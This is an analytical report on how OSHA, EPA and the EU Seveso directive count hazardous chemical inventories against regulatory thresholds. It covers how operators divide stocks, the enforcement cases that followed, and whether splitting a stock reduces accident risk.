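The propane and butane example comes from EPA's *Determining thresholds for different chemicals in interconnected vessels*. If the gases are in separate vessels, EPA compares the quantity of each with the 10,000-pound threshold. If they are blended, it treats the whole 12,000 pounds as one regulated substance. Blending doesn't increase the amount of gas that could escape and explode, so it is hard to see why the rule should apply to one arrangement and not the other.

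EPA counts the full weight of a flammable mixture if a listed substance makes up at least 1 percent of it and the mixture has the National Fire Protection Association's highest flammability rating. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an operator who doesn't want to count the whole mixture must show that it doesn't have that rating. For toxic mixtures, EPA counts only the weight of the toxic chemical. It explained in 1994 that a highly flammable mixture is known to be hazardous as a whole, while a diluted toxic chemical may not be toxic enough to meet the criteria for EPA's list.

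OSHA also counts the full weight of a flammable mixture, including the parts that don't burn. In an example from the directive reprinted by AKOSH, a process contains 8,000 pounds of flammable liquid mixed with 2,000 pounds of a fine, non-combustible solid. The mixture still counts as a flammable liquid, so the total is 10,000 pounds and the standard applies, though it would not apply to the 8,000 pounds of liquid alone.

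For toxic mixtures, OSHA now generally counts only the weight of the listed chemical, under a policy set out in its *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals and Covered Concentrations* (2016). EPA's older guidance, which describes OSHA as counting the entire weight of the mixture, is out of date.

OSHA changed its policy on concentration partly because of a failed prosecution. Its list of 137 chemicals gave a minimum concentration for only 11. In 1992 OSHA said that the others counted only in pure form. By 1994 it was counting them at "commercial grade", the highest concentration typically on sale, but had not made clear whether the solvent counted too. In 1999 an explosion occurred at Concept Sciences, a company in Allentown, Pennsylvania, that was processing an 86.5 percent solution of hydroxylamine. The process reached the threshold only if the water in the solution counted.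 In *U.S. v. Ward* (2001), a federal court found that OSHA's letters had not given the company's president fair notice that the standard applied, and dismissed the criminal indictment.

Under OSHA's 2016 policy, if a chemical with no listed concentration makes up at least 1 percent of a mixture by weight, the employer counts the weight of that chemical alone. A 2,000-pound mixture with 50 percent chloropicrin counts as 1,000 pounds, twice the 500-pound threshold. OSHA took the 1 percent cut-off from EPA, which had adopted it after public comment. The policy is clearer than the old one, but it would not have brought the Concept Sciences process under the standard, because the employer would not have counted the water.

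OSHA and the EPA both let operators leave a toxic chemical out of the total for any part of the process where its partial pressure (its share of the vapour pressure above the liquid) is below 10 millimetres of mercury. Operators must document the partial pressure. OSHA gives the example of 11,000 pounds of a 3 percent solution of a chemical with a 100-pound threshold. The solution contains 330 pounds of the chemical, but none of it counts towards the threshold because its partial pressure is 7 millimetres.

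This exemption makes sense for poisons, which threaten people at a distance mainly by evaporating. It is less suitable for the reactive chemicals on OSHA's list. OSHA finds that alkylaluminum mixtures qualify for the exemption at any concentration under normal handling and storage conditions, yet many of these compounds catch fire on contact with air, whether or not they evaporate easily.

A dilute mixture that is left out of the count can still be covered. If the more concentrated parts of a process reach the threshold, OSHA applies the standard to the whole interconnected process, including the parts where the concentration is below 1 percent.

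### Exceptions to the one percent test

Where OSHA's list gives a concentration, that figure replaces the 1 percent cutoff. Diacetyl peroxide, for example, is listed only at concentrations above 70 percent, with a threshold of 5,000 pounds. Ten thousand pounds of a 50 percent solution contain 5,000 pounds of the peroxide, but none of it counts toward the threshold. The list excludes solutions of exactly 70 percent, but an example in OSHA's 2016 memorandum includes them.

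OSHA covers formaldehyde solutions of 37 percent or more and counts the weight of the whole solution. An operator with 1,500 pounds of a 50 percent solution exceeds the 1,000-pound threshold, although the solution contains only 750 pounds of formaldehyde. OSHA's answer on cellulose nitrate is harder to follow because it applies the one percent test, which leaves out the water, but then refers to the total quantity of the mixture.

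OSHA's entries for "anhydrous" chemicals do not include solutions in water, so its standard does not cover muriatic acid, a solution of hydrogen chloride. OSHA lists ammonia solutions separately, but only above 44 percent, while EPA counts ammonia in solutions of 20 percent or more. A tank with 100,000 pounds of a 30 percent solution contains 30,000 pounds of ammonia, which is above EPA's 20,000-pound threshold for solutions, but OSHA counts none of it. A solution of dimethylamine is also outside OSHA's anhydrous entry but can still count as a flammable liquid.

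The Seveso directive treats a mixture like a pure substance if it contains enough of the substance to put it in a hazard class under European law. For the named carcinogens, the annex sets its own limit of 5 percent and includes mixtures above it. Two tonnes of a 6 percent hydrazine solution would therefore reach the upper-tier threshold of 2 tonnes, although they contain only 120 kilograms of hydrazine.

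### Exactly at the threshold

OSHA and the European Union impose duties at or above a threshold, while EPA imposes them only above it. A process with exactly 10,000 pounds of propane is subject to the PSM standard but not to the RMP rule. This difference can matter because chemicals often come in standard-size containers. Suppliers commonly sell chlorine in 150-pound cylinders, for instance, and ten of them hold exactly OSHA's threshold of 1,500 pounds.

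### How a wider count can cover less

The Seveso directive adds up quantities over a larger area than the American rules and combines more substances, but it would cover none of the inventories in the table. Its lower-tier threshold for chlorine is about 15 times OSHA's and 9 times EPA's. Both American rules cover a site with a single 5-tonne chlorine tank, but the directive does not.

The directive's wider count makes a difference when the stock is scattered. Suppose a site keeps chlorine in isolated stores, each just below OSHA's threshold of 0.68 tonnes. OSHA never adds them together, while the directive does and would cover the site once it had fifteen such stores, enough to reach the directive's 10-tonne threshold. If each store were just below EPA's threshold instead, it would take nine. In general, when each store is just below the OSHA or EPA threshold for a substance, the directive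 applies only if the number of stores exceeds the directive's threshold divided by that lower one.

The ratio of the directive's threshold to OSHA's varies widely between substances. For hydrogen, OSHA's threshold is 4.54 tonnes and the directive's is 5, so two isolated stores of 3 tonnes each would put a site in the directive's lower tier but leave it outside OSHA's standard. For ordinary flammable liquids, the directive's threshold is about 1,100 times OSHA's.

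Combining a small unit of aggregation with a low threshold makes some sense. In 1994 EPA rejected a site-wide count because the total might not represent what a single accident could involve, much the same reason OSHA had given. If the count is meant to approximate one accident, a fairly small quantity can justify duties. A site-wide total is a poorer guide to the worst single accident, so a higher threshold is easier to defend, although this doesn't explain why the ratios for hydrogen and flammable liquids differ so much.

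Exemptions can matter more than either the threshold or the unit of aggregation. A depot with 3,000 tonnes of petrol in unpressurised tanks is in the Seveso lower tier. OSHA exempts flammable liquids in such tanks, and EPA doesn't count petrol in distribution or related storage for use as engine fuel, so neither American rule would cover the depot however much petrol it stored.

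## How do operators divide inventories, and how do regulators respond?

An operator who knows the thresholds and exemptions can arrange its inventory around them, and much of this is lawful. The American rules depend on how much a process holds, so a company has fewer duties if it holds less and can prove it. If it holds more than it records, it is misreporting. An operator who counts honestly can still break the rules by misjudging where a process ends or by relying on an exemption that a court later rejects.

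### Smaller lots kept apart

OSHA expressly allows employers to divide a stock and spread it out. Under the directive reprinted by AKOSH, an employer may have a threshold quantity or more in total and still fall outside the PSM standard if it "segregates" the stock into smaller lots in separate systems or locations. Each lot must be below the threshold, and the lots must be neither interconnected nor co-located. OSHA cites a letter of September 1992 for this, so the policy is almost as old as the standard. SAFTENG's *Is “dispersal of inventory” an accepted method to maintain inventories* gives safety managers the same answer, "YES".

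EPA likewise accepts separate lots that one accident could not involve, provided the operator has "a sound technical and scientific basis" for that judgement.

The lots must be physically separate, and using them one at a time is not enough. A lawyer in Oregon asked OSHA about a planned store with twelve tanks holding 1,200 pounds of chlorine each, 300 pounds below the threshold. The plant would pump from only one tank at a time, and the lawyer argued that a release above the threshold was not reasonably foreseeable. OSHA (1995) counted all 14,400 pounds because the drawings showed that the tanks were interconnected. It added that the threshold determines when the standard applies, not how much would escape in an accident.

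That last remark is hard to reconcile with OSHA's reason for accepting segregated lots, which is that one accident could not release them all. The two positions are consistent only if connected tanks can always empty together, as OSHA presumes.

An employer can also move a stock off the main site, where it may be exempt regardless of size. OSHA exempts "normally unoccupied remote facilities", where nobody is permanently stationed and an accident could not affect people or buildings elsewhere. Its example is a water treatment plant that uses one-ton chlorine cylinders and is four miles from the main facility. Each cylinder holds 2,000 pounds, above the 1,500-pound threshold, but workers spend an average of only 1.5 worker-hours a day there, plus some weekly and monthly maintenance. A storage area in a distant corner of a larger plant does not qualify, and meeting the separation distances in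 a fire code does not make a site remote.

This exemption makes sense for a standard that protects workers, since hardly any work at the remote site, but it ignores the risk to people who live nearby. EPA's rule has no equivalent exemption, so it would cover two such cylinders stored together, which exceed its 2,500-pound threshold for chlorine.

In Europe, spreading a stock around an establishment makes no difference unless each isolated lot is within the 2 percent limit.

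### A cap just below the threshold

An operator can also keep all its stock in one place but always below the threshold. OSHA does not add up what passes through a process over time, but the employer must be able to show that the process never contains a threshold quantity.

The warehouse with the aerosol cans shows how strict this is. Its stock of propellant was sometimes above 10,000 pounds and sometimes below, and the employer had no controls to limit it because it needed to vary its inventory. When asked, OSHA said that the standard did not apply while the stock was below the threshold, but that every element of the standard must be in place if the stock reaches the threshold at any moment. An employer can hardly write a hazard analysis and train its staff for a few busy weeks and then drop the programme, so periods below the threshold save it very little.

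OSHA does not list what would count as proof. Delivery records and continuous tank readings would presumably help, and a tank too small to hold the threshold quantity would be better still. EPA does not require such a small tank. It does not count unused capacity, so a 20,000-pound tank that is never more than 45 percent full counts as 9,000 pounds.

A cap of this kind is an administrative control, and OSHA does not accept administrative controls as the boundary of a process. The difference may be that a cap limits how much of a substance is present, while a shutoff valve limits how much escapes. An inspector can check the amount present on any day from invoices and gauge readings, but the amount that would escape can only be predicted until there is an accident.

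The cap has no margin for error. If a plant has 9,500 pounds of anhydrous ammonia in a tank and accepts a delivery of 600 pounds, it crosses both the OSHA and EPA thresholds. An operator who reliably stays at 9,500 pounds is acting lawfully, even if the aim is obviously to avoid the rules, but one who logs 9,500 pounds while holding 10,100 is misreporting, and no argument about process boundaries would excuse that.

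### Several small systems in place of one

Cold stores, food factories and ice rinks use anhydrous ammonia as a refrigerant, and the OSHA and EPA thresholds for it are both 10,000 pounds. A warehouse that needs 18,000 pounds could have one large system or two independent ones with 9,000 pounds each. Neither rule applies to the two smaller systems if no ammonia line joins them and one accident would not release ammonia from both.

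Keeping the two systems independent takes some discipline. If workers repairing one system pump 2,000 pounds of its ammonia into the other, the second system then holds 11,000 pounds. The hose also connects the two systems, regardless of how much ammonia is moved. Location matters too. On OSHA's reasoning about the two ammonia tanks, neighbouring systems could count separately, but EPA would want the operator to consider a fire that reaches both.

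In one EPA case, Cold Storage Solutions and three related companies had such systems at four refrigerated warehouses in Lakeville, Massachusetts. Each system held between 5,000 and 9,000 pounds, according to the copy of EPA's case summary in AI Analytics' *Cold Storage Solutions*. Together they must have held at least 20,000 pounds, twice the threshold. EPA nonetheless brought four separate actions under the Clean Air Act's general duty clause, which has no threshold.

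EPA found that the companies had not properly identified hazards, labelled their equipment or prepared for emergencies. Ammonia leaked at one warehouse during the inspection, forcing an evacuation. Cooling Post's *Cold storage firm fined for ammonia violations* reports that the companies agreed to pay $108,000 in fines and carry out $345,000 of environmental projects.

The summary contains no sign that the companies divided the ammonia to avoid the RMP rule. Four warehouses may simply have needed four refrigeration systems. The case still shows how EPA treated an arrangement that looks the same from outside whether or not the owner designed it to stay below the threshold.

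Three of the four companies had also failed to file inventory forms under the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which requires sites to tell state and local authorities what they store. For ammonia, that duty begins at 500 pounds, a twentieth of the RMP threshold. Splitting a system in two is therefore unlikely to keep it off the local fire department's list if the owner files the forms.

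### Dividing the ownership or the land

The companies in Lakeville were separate legal entities, but this probably did not affect the count. If the systems were physically independent, each was below the threshold regardless of who owned it. If pipes had connected them on one site, their inventories would have been counted together because they were under common ownership. Only a sale to an independent company could then have split the count.

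EPA's treatment of farms is an exception, because the number of owners matters there. A farmer who holds ammonia as fertiliser for use on a farm is exempt, whatever the quantity. EPA's general guidance excludes farm cooperatives, and groups of farmers who buy, use and sell ammonia, from the exemption. Ten farmers who each keep 12,000 pounds on their own farms have no RMP duties, but if they form a cooperative and store the same 120,000 pounds in one place, the cooperative does. The rule gives farmers a reason to store their ammonia separately, though it also exempts a single farmer with a very large tank.

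Having one business own a building and another use it offers less protection against the general duty clause. In a settlement over ammonia in Gloucester, Massachusetts, EPA (2024) named a real estate company, a cold storage company and a seafood processor. The three agreed to pay a total of $25,000 and carry out two environmental projects.

### Stock left in trucks and railcars

Chemicals in transport do not count towards the OSHA or EPA threshold, so an operator could try to stay below the thresholds by storing them in vehicles. EPA's *Are chemicals in a tank car exempt from threshold determinations* confirms that this exemption applies only while the truck or locomotive stays attached.

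Multistar Industries, the company in the Ninth Circuit case, ran a site in Othello, Washington, that transferred chemicals from rail to truck. In 2017 it began keeping trimethylamine, a highly flammable chemical, in railcars there. According to EPA's *Court orders Washington company to comply with regulations* (2023), the site held an average of 156,988 pounds in 2018 and 696,380 pounds from 2019 on. The second figure is about 70 times the 10,000-pound threshold.

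Bulk Transporter's *On whose authority* gives the company's side. Multistar, which was holding a customer's tank cars, argued that EPA had no authority over an operation the Department of Transportation already regulated. It relied on the transport exemption, not on keeping each lot small. A railcar can hold far more than 10,000 pounds, so Multistar needed the cars excluded entirely.

The Ninth Circuit refused the exemption partly because Multistar held the chemical mainly for storage. It also noted that none of the cars was under active shipping papers. The penalty covered five violations of the RMP rule and two of the right-to-know law, and the appeal judges considered it well below the maximum. The trial court had also ordered Multistar to comply at once and report to EPA twice a year for five years. Multistar had taken steps to comply only after EPA began investigating in 2019, and had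 still not fully complied by the trial.

A North Carolina case involved both parked railcars and divided control. According to SAFTENG's *Butane Railcar(s) stored on a siding in NC*, a butane owner leased a siding from a small railroad, the Aberdeen Carolina & Western. Railcars full of butane stood there for 168 days in 2012 and 360 days in 2015. State officials said the railroad was in effect running a butane warehouse and took action against the railroad. EPA's policy coordinator for the RMP rule testified that it did not matter whether the company storing the cars was a railroad.

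The administrative law judge agreed in 2018, writing that it would be odd if companies could "circumvent RMP requirements by contracting with railroads" to keep their cars on nearby tracks for months. No other American ruling on these rules addresses avoidance as directly. But the judge used avoidance only as a reason to accept EPA's interpretation. He did not need to find that the butane's owner had meant to escape the rule, because a parked railcar counts regardless of motive.

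Holland & Knight's *Chemical Transporters Face Ongoing Challenges from EPA's Focus on "Transit-Related" Activity* (2024) explains that EPA proposed a 48-hour time limit but removed it from the final rule of March 2024 after strong objections from industry. SAFTENG mentions an unofficial rule of thumb of four or five days. The test that the Ninth Circuit accepted is stricter than either because it has no waiting period, so a rail car that has stood for an hour without its locomotive is already outside the exemption. EPA may not enforce the test that strictly, but an operator who relies on a few days' grace has no official source to cite.

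A company can still use the transport exclusion lawfully by unloading straight from a vehicle into its process. In one of OSHA's examples, a petrol terminal adds butane in winter to make the petrol evaporate more easily. The terminal has no butane tank, and a truck or railcar delivers the butane, which mixes with petrol in a pipe and flows into the petrol tank. OSHA does not count the butane in the vehicle while the driver is in control, and petrol in unpressurised storage is exempt, so the PSM standard does not apply. The standard would apply if the terminal kept 10,000 pounds of butane in its own pressurised tank.

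If a driver unhooks a trailer holding a threshold quantity and leaves, OSHA treats the trailer like a parked railcar. The employer must include it in the hazard analysis and maintenance programme even if another company owns it. OSHA also does not treat railcars and trailers of flammable liquid as unpressurised tanks, because their relief valves generally open at a pressure well above the limit for such tanks.

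### Dilution and change of use

Some thresholds apply only above a certain concentration, so diluting a chemical with water can exclude it from the count. OSHA's list includes hydrogen peroxide at 52 percent or more, with a threshold of 7,500 pounds. In one of OSHA's examples, a truck delivers a 60 percent solution. The driver, without help from the plant's workers, adds water between the delivery hose and the storage tank so that the solution is below 52 percent when it reaches the tank.

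OSHA does not apply the standard, because transport regulators cover the contents of the truck and the solution in the tank is too weak to count toward the threshold. For example, diluting 15,000 pounds of 60 percent solution to 50 percent produces 18,000 pounds of solution that does not count, even though it still contains the same 9,000 pounds of peroxide.

The order of the steps matters. If the plant pumped the 60 percent solution into the tank first and diluted it there, the tank would hold more than a threshold quantity of concentrated peroxide, and the rule applies even if that lasts only a moment. OSHA's example also specifies that the process never contains 7,500 pounds. The reason for this condition is unclear if the diluted peroxide doesn't count, so an employer with a very large tank might want to ask OSHA before relying on the answer.

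Operators can also divide a stock by purpose. EPA does not count flammable substances that a site uses as fuel, and if only part of a stock is used that way, EPA excludes only that part. Suppose a plant burns half of its 16,000 pounds of propane for heating and uses the other half as a raw material. EPA counts 8,000 pounds, which is below the threshold, even if all the propane is in one tank.

OSHA's exemption for hydrocarbon fuel is narrower. It applies only if the employer uses the fuel solely as fuel and the fuel is not part of a process with another hazardous chemical above its threshold. In one example, an aluminium plant heats its furnaces with propane and treats the molten metal with chlorine. Because the chlorine store is above its threshold, the standard also covers the furnaces and their propane supply.

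### How common is this?

Individual cases show that some operators use these methods, but there is little evidence of how many do. The number is hard to find because the rules do not require sites below the threshold to report to OSHA or EPA. Operators that drop below EPA's threshold do have to tell EPA that the rule no longer applies, but a count of these notices would not separate sites that split their stock from those that closed, switched to another chemical or actually reduced their stock.

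A better test would compare the number of ammonia systems holding 9,000 to 10,000 pounds with the number holding 10,000 to 11,000. If there were many more in the first group, operators would probably be sizing systems to stay below the threshold. Right-to-know filings might supply the figures, since they are required at a much smaller quantity. The enforcement cases cannot supply them, because EPA's New England office deliberately looked for systems below 10,000 pounds.

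Even a clear cluster below the threshold would not show misconduct, because OSHA recommends smaller stocks. An operator who replaces a 12,000-pound system with a 9,000-pound one has followed that advice. Distinguishing this from splitting requires knowing whether the total on the site fell.

### Duties without a threshold

The general duty clause still applies to sites that fall outside the RMP rule because their inventories are split. The clause, in section 112(r) of the Clean Air Act, covers anyone who makes, processes, handles or stores an extremely hazardous substance at a stationary source, in any quantity. The operator must identify the hazards of a release, design and maintain a safe facility, and limit the consequences if a release happens. An operator who divides 18,000 pounds of ammonia between two systems still has all of these duties for both systems.

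EPA has used the clause repeatedly against small ammonia systems, especially in New England. Londonderry Freezer Warehouse in New Hampshire had less than 10,000 pounds of ammonia. EPA (2019) alleged that it had rusted valves, inadequate alarms and ventilation, and poor access to the emergency controls. The company paid $78,200 and spent more than $215,000 to bring the site into compliance. A fish processor and cold store with about 8,700 pounds settled a similar case for $122,000, with an environmental project, according to SAFTENG's *EPA issues RMP GDC citations @ cold storage warehouse and distribution facility*.

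The clause can also cover a system below the threshold at a site that is already under the RMP rule. Cooling Post reports that EPA settled with Jasper Wyman over breaches of the rule and, separately, over a refrigeration system with less than 10,000 pounds of ammonia. EPA did not need to show that the smaller system was part of a larger process. Using the clause is much easier for a regulator than proving that two systems are interconnected or that one fire could reach both.

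The clause's weakness is that, unlike the RMP rule, it sets no detailed programme, so EPA has to argue from the clause's general wording and from what the industry considers good practice. In the Lakeville cases, EPA compared the companies with industry standards for ammonia systems of their size. That approach works for refrigeration, where such standards exist and cover small systems, but it would be harder to apply to an unusual chemical process.

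EPA also has to find the sites, since the clause does not require anyone to register. Its New England office publicised the duty, then sent information requests to facilities with less than 10,000 pounds of ammonia, asking whether they had carried out a process hazard review. Those that had not could receive a reduced penalty if they completed one with an outside expert and met the local emergency services to plan for a release. This gets small operators to do the most important part of the work at a modest cost, but only where a regional office makes the effort.

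EPA was still using the clause in January 2026, when it announced a $138,506 penalty for Smithfield Packaged Meats over ammonia at its plant in Springfield, Massachusetts (EPA, 2026). The current proposal to relax the RMP rule would not remove the clause, because Congress put it in the statute. In August 2026, Spencer Fane expected the final rule later that year (*EPA proposes significant revisions to risk management program regulations*, 2026).

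OSHA goes further for explosives. The PSM standard applies to anyone who manufactures them, in any amount. In one of OSHA's examples, an employer grinds ammonium perchlorate and adds it to rocket propellant, always in batches below the threshold for that chemical. The whole standard still applies because the employer makes the propellant. An employer cannot avoid the standard by splitting its inventory, but very small manufacturers must also follow the full programme. Such a rule is easier to justify for explosives than for chemicals that thousands of ordinary businesses keep in small amounts.

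### Neighbours, early notice and warehouses

The Seveso directive partly addresses the problem of stocks divided between companies. Article 9 requires authorities to identify establishments whose location, proximity to each other and inventories could make a major accident more likely or more serious. This is called the domino effect, in which an accident at one site sets off another at a neighbouring site. The operators of these establishments must exchange information and take the combined hazard into account in their prevention policies, safety reports and emergency plans. They must also cooperate in informing the public and neighbouring sites not covered by the directive.

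Article 9 improves what operators know about each other but does not change how they count their inventories. It applies only to establishments that have already reached a threshold on their own, so it does not cover the two unrelated companies with 6 tonnes each, and the authority has no duty to assess them as a pair. If one of them had 11 tonnes, above the 10-tonne threshold, it would have to cooperate in informing its neighbour, but the neighbour would still have no Seveso duties of its own.

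Under Australia's model work health and safety regulations, an operator must notify the regulator once a site's hazardous chemicals exceed 10 percent of the threshold. The regulator can then hold an inquiry and, if it considers that a major incident could happen there, designate the site as a major hazard facility with the full set of duties, even though it is below the threshold. If the threshold were 10 tonnes, an operator who split 12 tonnes between two sites to keep both below it would still have to notify the regulator about both, because each would hold well over 1 tonne.

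This removes much of the benefit of stopping at 95 percent of the threshold. The operator cannot be sure of escaping the duties, and the regulator knows the site exists, which is knowledge EPA lacks under the general duty clause. However, operators have less certainty, and the regulator has to look at many sites that turn out to be harmless. The system also depends on the regulator being willing to use the power. It does not help with very small lots, since a stock divided among enough separate sites could fall below 10 percent at each.

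France changed its own classification of warehouses after a fire in Rouen in September 2019. The fire burned more than 9,000 tonnes of goods at Lubrizol, a chemical company, and in the neighbouring warehouses of Normandie Logistique. French law sorts industrial sites under numbered headings, each with its own thresholds, and has separate headings for materials such as paper, wood and plastics. A warehouse with mixed stock could have its goods assessed under several of these headings, with a fairly small amount under each.

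Under a French decree of September 2020, a warehouse with more than 500 tonnes of combustible goods comes under the general warehouse heading, unless it is used for goods that belong to a single other heading. Operators can therefore no longer keep a large warehouse in a lighter category by storing a mixture of goods. Like the Seveso summation rule, the decree stops operators from dividing a hazard by type of material, which makes sense because a fire would burn paper and plastic together. It does not combine the stocks of separate companies, so Lubrizol and the neighbour whose warehouses held some of its products would still be classified separately today.

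## Does dividing an inventory reduce the danger?

OSHA's reason for letting employers divide a stock, quoted in its 2007 Federal Register notice, is that smaller amounts in several processes "would not present as great a risk of catastrophe" as a threshold quantity in one. This reason concerns the worst accident, but a short calculation shows that dividing the stock need not reduce the average harm per year.

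### One tank or four

Suppose a tank holds a quantity Q and has a small probability p of failing and releasing all of it in any year. The harm, such as the number of people injured, grows as Q^a. Doubling the release doubles the harm if a is 1, less than doubles it if a is less than 1, and more than doubles it if a is greater than 1.

With one tank, the expected harm per year is p × Q^a. Now the operator divides the stock among n equal tanks, each with the same independent chance p of failing. There are n times as many failures, but each releases only Q/n, so the expected release is still p × Q. The largest single release falls to Q/n. The expected harm becomes

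n × p × (Q/n)^a = p × Q^a × n^(1−a)

For four tanks, the factor n^(1−a) doubles the expected harm if a is 0.5, leaves it unchanged if a is 1, and halves it if a is 1.5.

Real tanks are not fully independent. If s is the chance that an accident at one tank spreads and empties all the others, the factor becomes (1 − s) × n^(1−a) + s × n. Four tanks also have more fittings than one and may need more deliveries, which can raise each tank's failure rate. The table uses illustrative values of a 10 percent chance of spread and a 50 percent higher failure rate.

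| Expected harm from four tanks, if one tank = 1 | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tanks | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| With a 10 percent chance of spread | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.85 |
| With the same chance of spread and a 50 percent higher failure rate | 3.3 | 1.95 | 1.28 |

Even when a is 1.5 and the failure rate does not rise, splitting has no benefit once the chance of spread reaches one in seven.

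OSHA's claim about catastrophe is better supported. Suppose each tank has a yearly chance p of failing, and a failure has a chance s of spreading to all the other tanks. The yearly chance of losing the whole stock this way is p with one tank and 4 × s × p with four, or 0.4p if s is 10 percent. The chance is lower with four tanks as long as s is below a quarter. A fire from outside that engulfs all four tanks would also have engulfed the single tank, so it adds about the same risk to both arrangements.

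### How far gas and blast reach

We can estimate *a* from the tables in EPA's *Risk Management Program Guidance for Offsite Consequence Analysis* (1999). For a toxic gas, EPA tells operators to assume that the whole quantity escapes in ten minutes. In open country, 25,000 pounds of chlorine then reaches harmful concentrations up to 10 miles away, and 100,000 pounds up to 20 miles. Four times the quantity doubles the distance and so quadruples the area. If people live evenly across that area, *a* is about 1, and four separate tanks expose as many people on average as one large tank. For sulphur dioxide, the distance grows slightly faster, from 7.7 miles for 10,000 pounds to 17 miles for 40,000 pounds, which makes *a* about 1.1.

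Blast distances grow much more slowly. EPA calculates how far from an exploding vapour cloud the pressure reaches 1 pound per square inch, enough to shatter windows and partly demolish houses. This distance grows with the cube root of the quantity, so it is 0.1 miles for 2,000 pounds of propane and 1 mile for 2 million pounds. The area grows as the quantity to the power 2/3. With a = 2/3, four independent tanks expose about 59 percent more people on average than one tank holding the same total, even if no accident spreads to another tank.

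EPA chose cautious assumptions, such as calm, stable air, so its distances usually overestimate the reach of a release. This matters less here because the comparison depends on how distance changes with quantity. The uneven distribution of people around chemical plants is a more serious problem. By EPA's formula, a release of 50,000 pounds of propane reaches 0.3 miles, while a quarter of that amount reaches about 0.19. If the nearest houses are a quarter of a mile away, a release from one of four smaller tanks would not reach them, so dividing the stock protects them completely unless an accident spreads from tank to tank.

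Dividing the inventory increases the danger to a worker standing beside the tanks, because an explosion would probably kill that worker whether it involved 12,500 pounds or 50,000. For that worker a is close to 0, and four tanks nearby mean four chances of dying instead of one. This is awkward for OSHA, whose standard exists to protect workers. Spreading the tanks out helps only if fewer people then work near each one.

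### Two storage sites on paper

A few engineers have tried to calculate the best number of tanks. Bernechea, Zamarripa and Arnaldos, in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Hazardous Substance Storage Facilities*, modelled a store of 19,000 kilograms of chlorine with 18 people living 300 metres away. They assumed that a failure could not spread between tanks. The risk fell as the number of tanks increased to seven, but three tanks gave the best compromise between risk and building costs.

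The result is weaker than it looks because it is based on the risk from the single worst tank, not the total risk from all of them. For seven identical tanks, it includes the failures of only one. By that measure, splitting reduces the risk whenever a smaller release does less harm, even if *a* is well below 1 and the total expected harm goes up.

In their formulas, which are more useful than their totals, the indoor concentration of chlorine at 300 metres rises as the released mass to the power 0.74. The effect on people depends on the square of the concentration, so the toxic dose at the houses rises as the mass to the power 1.48. If deaths rose in proportion to the dose, splitting the chlorine equally among four tanks would roughly halve the expected deaths there. The benefit would be smaller if even a quarter of the chlorine were enough to kill nearly everyone.

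In the model, however, a small leak through a 10-millimetre hole is twenty times as likely as the sudden loss of a whole tank. The leak lasts at most half an hour, so a smaller tank does not reduce the amount released unless it runs empty before then. Four tanks have four times as many of these leaks as one.

Bernechea and Arnaldos, in *Design Optimization of Storage Facilities Taking Into Account the Domino Effect*, did allow for accidents spreading from one tank to another. They modelled 50,000 kilograms of propane on a plot of 1,200 square metres, with 100 people between 302 and 430 metres away. Dividing the propane among five tanks gave the lowest risk. With six, the tanks stood so close together that a burning jet from a small hole in one could reach the next and set off further accidents.

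This study has the same flaw, since it also takes the maximum over tanks. Summing over all the tanks would favour fewer of them. But its point about crowding doesn't depend on using the maximum. On a fixed plot, every extra tank reduces the space between tanks, so the chance of spread rises with n.

### Accidents that spread between vessels

A realistic value for s is hard to find because most studies start with accidents that have already spread. *The significance of domino effect in chemical accidents*, a 2014 survey, covered 330 such accidents, 33 percent of them in storage areas. Accidents with one further step were six times as common as those with two. The survey did not count fires and explosions that stayed in one vessel, so this ratio does not help in estimating s.

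Hemmatian, Planas-Cuchi and Casal come closer in *Fire as a primary event of accident domino sequences*. They collected 167 accidents since 1960 in which a vessel of pressurised liquefied gas burst, and found a chain of events in 127, or 76 percent. That percentage is not the chance of spread between tanks, because a typical case involved only one vessel. Gas leaked from a road or rail tanker and caught fire, and the flames burst the same tanker.

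They also point out that toxic clouds do not significantly damage equipment. This supports OSHA's view that a leak in one ammonia tank will not normally cause the next to leak, and suggests that s is low for toxic gases stored away from anything flammable. For flammable gases, s is clearly higher, though these surveys are not enough to estimate it.

When accidents spread, they may involve only some of the tanks. *Exploring Loading and Unloading Operations in Relation to Domino Effects* (Chen, Reniers and Khakzad, 2019) describes six cases. Fire engulfed 20 of the 39 large tanks at Buncefield in England in 2005, and destroyed 17 of 48 at a fuel depot in Puerto Rico in 2009. At Jaipur in India, also in 2009, a leak during a transfer destroyed the whole site. It is therefore somewhat pessimistic to assume that spread always empties every tank, but an operator who plans for the loss of one tank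 could still lose many more.

### Smaller stocks and more deliveries

All six of those accidents began during loading or unloading. In Puerto Rico, a ship was filling several tanks in turn, and one overflowed after three others were full. Chen and colleagues cite a survey of 225 spreading accidents in which 13.3 percent happened during transfers. The share was 10.6 percent in the survey of 330 and 17 percent among the chains studied by Hemmatian and colleagues. These shares are large for operations that take up little of a plant's time. For transport as a whole, Claims Journal (2007) reported that about a quarter of serious incidents with hazardous substances occurred during loading or unloading.

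Chen and colleagues give a tank ten times its normal weight in their risk index while it is being filled or emptied. If the failure rate also rises tenfold during those periods, going from one three-hour delivery a week to four would raise the tank's average failure rate by roughly 42 percent. If smaller deliveries take proportionally less time, most of that increase disappears, but workers still connect and disconnect the hose four times as often.

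If a plant keeps only a quarter of its former stock, in one tank, and a is 1, its expected harm from tank failures falls unless the failure rate rises more than fourfold. For blast, with a at 2/3, the limit is about two and a half times. If the failure rate rose by 42 percent, the expected harm would be roughly 35 percent of its old level for chlorine and 56 percent for propane. This reduction is much larger and more reliable than the one from dividing the original stock among four tanks.

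But the calculation leaves out the delivery vehicle. *Emergency Shutdown Systems for Chlorine Transfer* (2007), from CSB, the federal board that investigates chemical accidents, compares two failures of railcar unloading hoses. In one, the emergency shutdown system malfunctioned and 48,000 pounds of chlorine escaped, about 19 times EPA's threshold. A working system kept the other release small. According to Claims Journal, the valves fitted to chlorine railcars are meant to protect against another valve breaking off in transit, not against leaks during unloading.

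A plant that halves the size of its storage tank but still receives full railcars has therefore done little about this kind of accident. OSHA advises ordering smaller shipments, and OSHAcademy's *Introduction to Process Safety Management (PSM)* repeats this advice to trainees, but it works best if the vehicles get smaller too. More trips also move some of the risk onto roads and railways. Few studies seem to directly compare the benefit of a smaller stock with the risk of extra deliveries, and the balance for a particular plant depends on its hoses, vehicles and routes.

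### Why EPA's worst case is a single vessel

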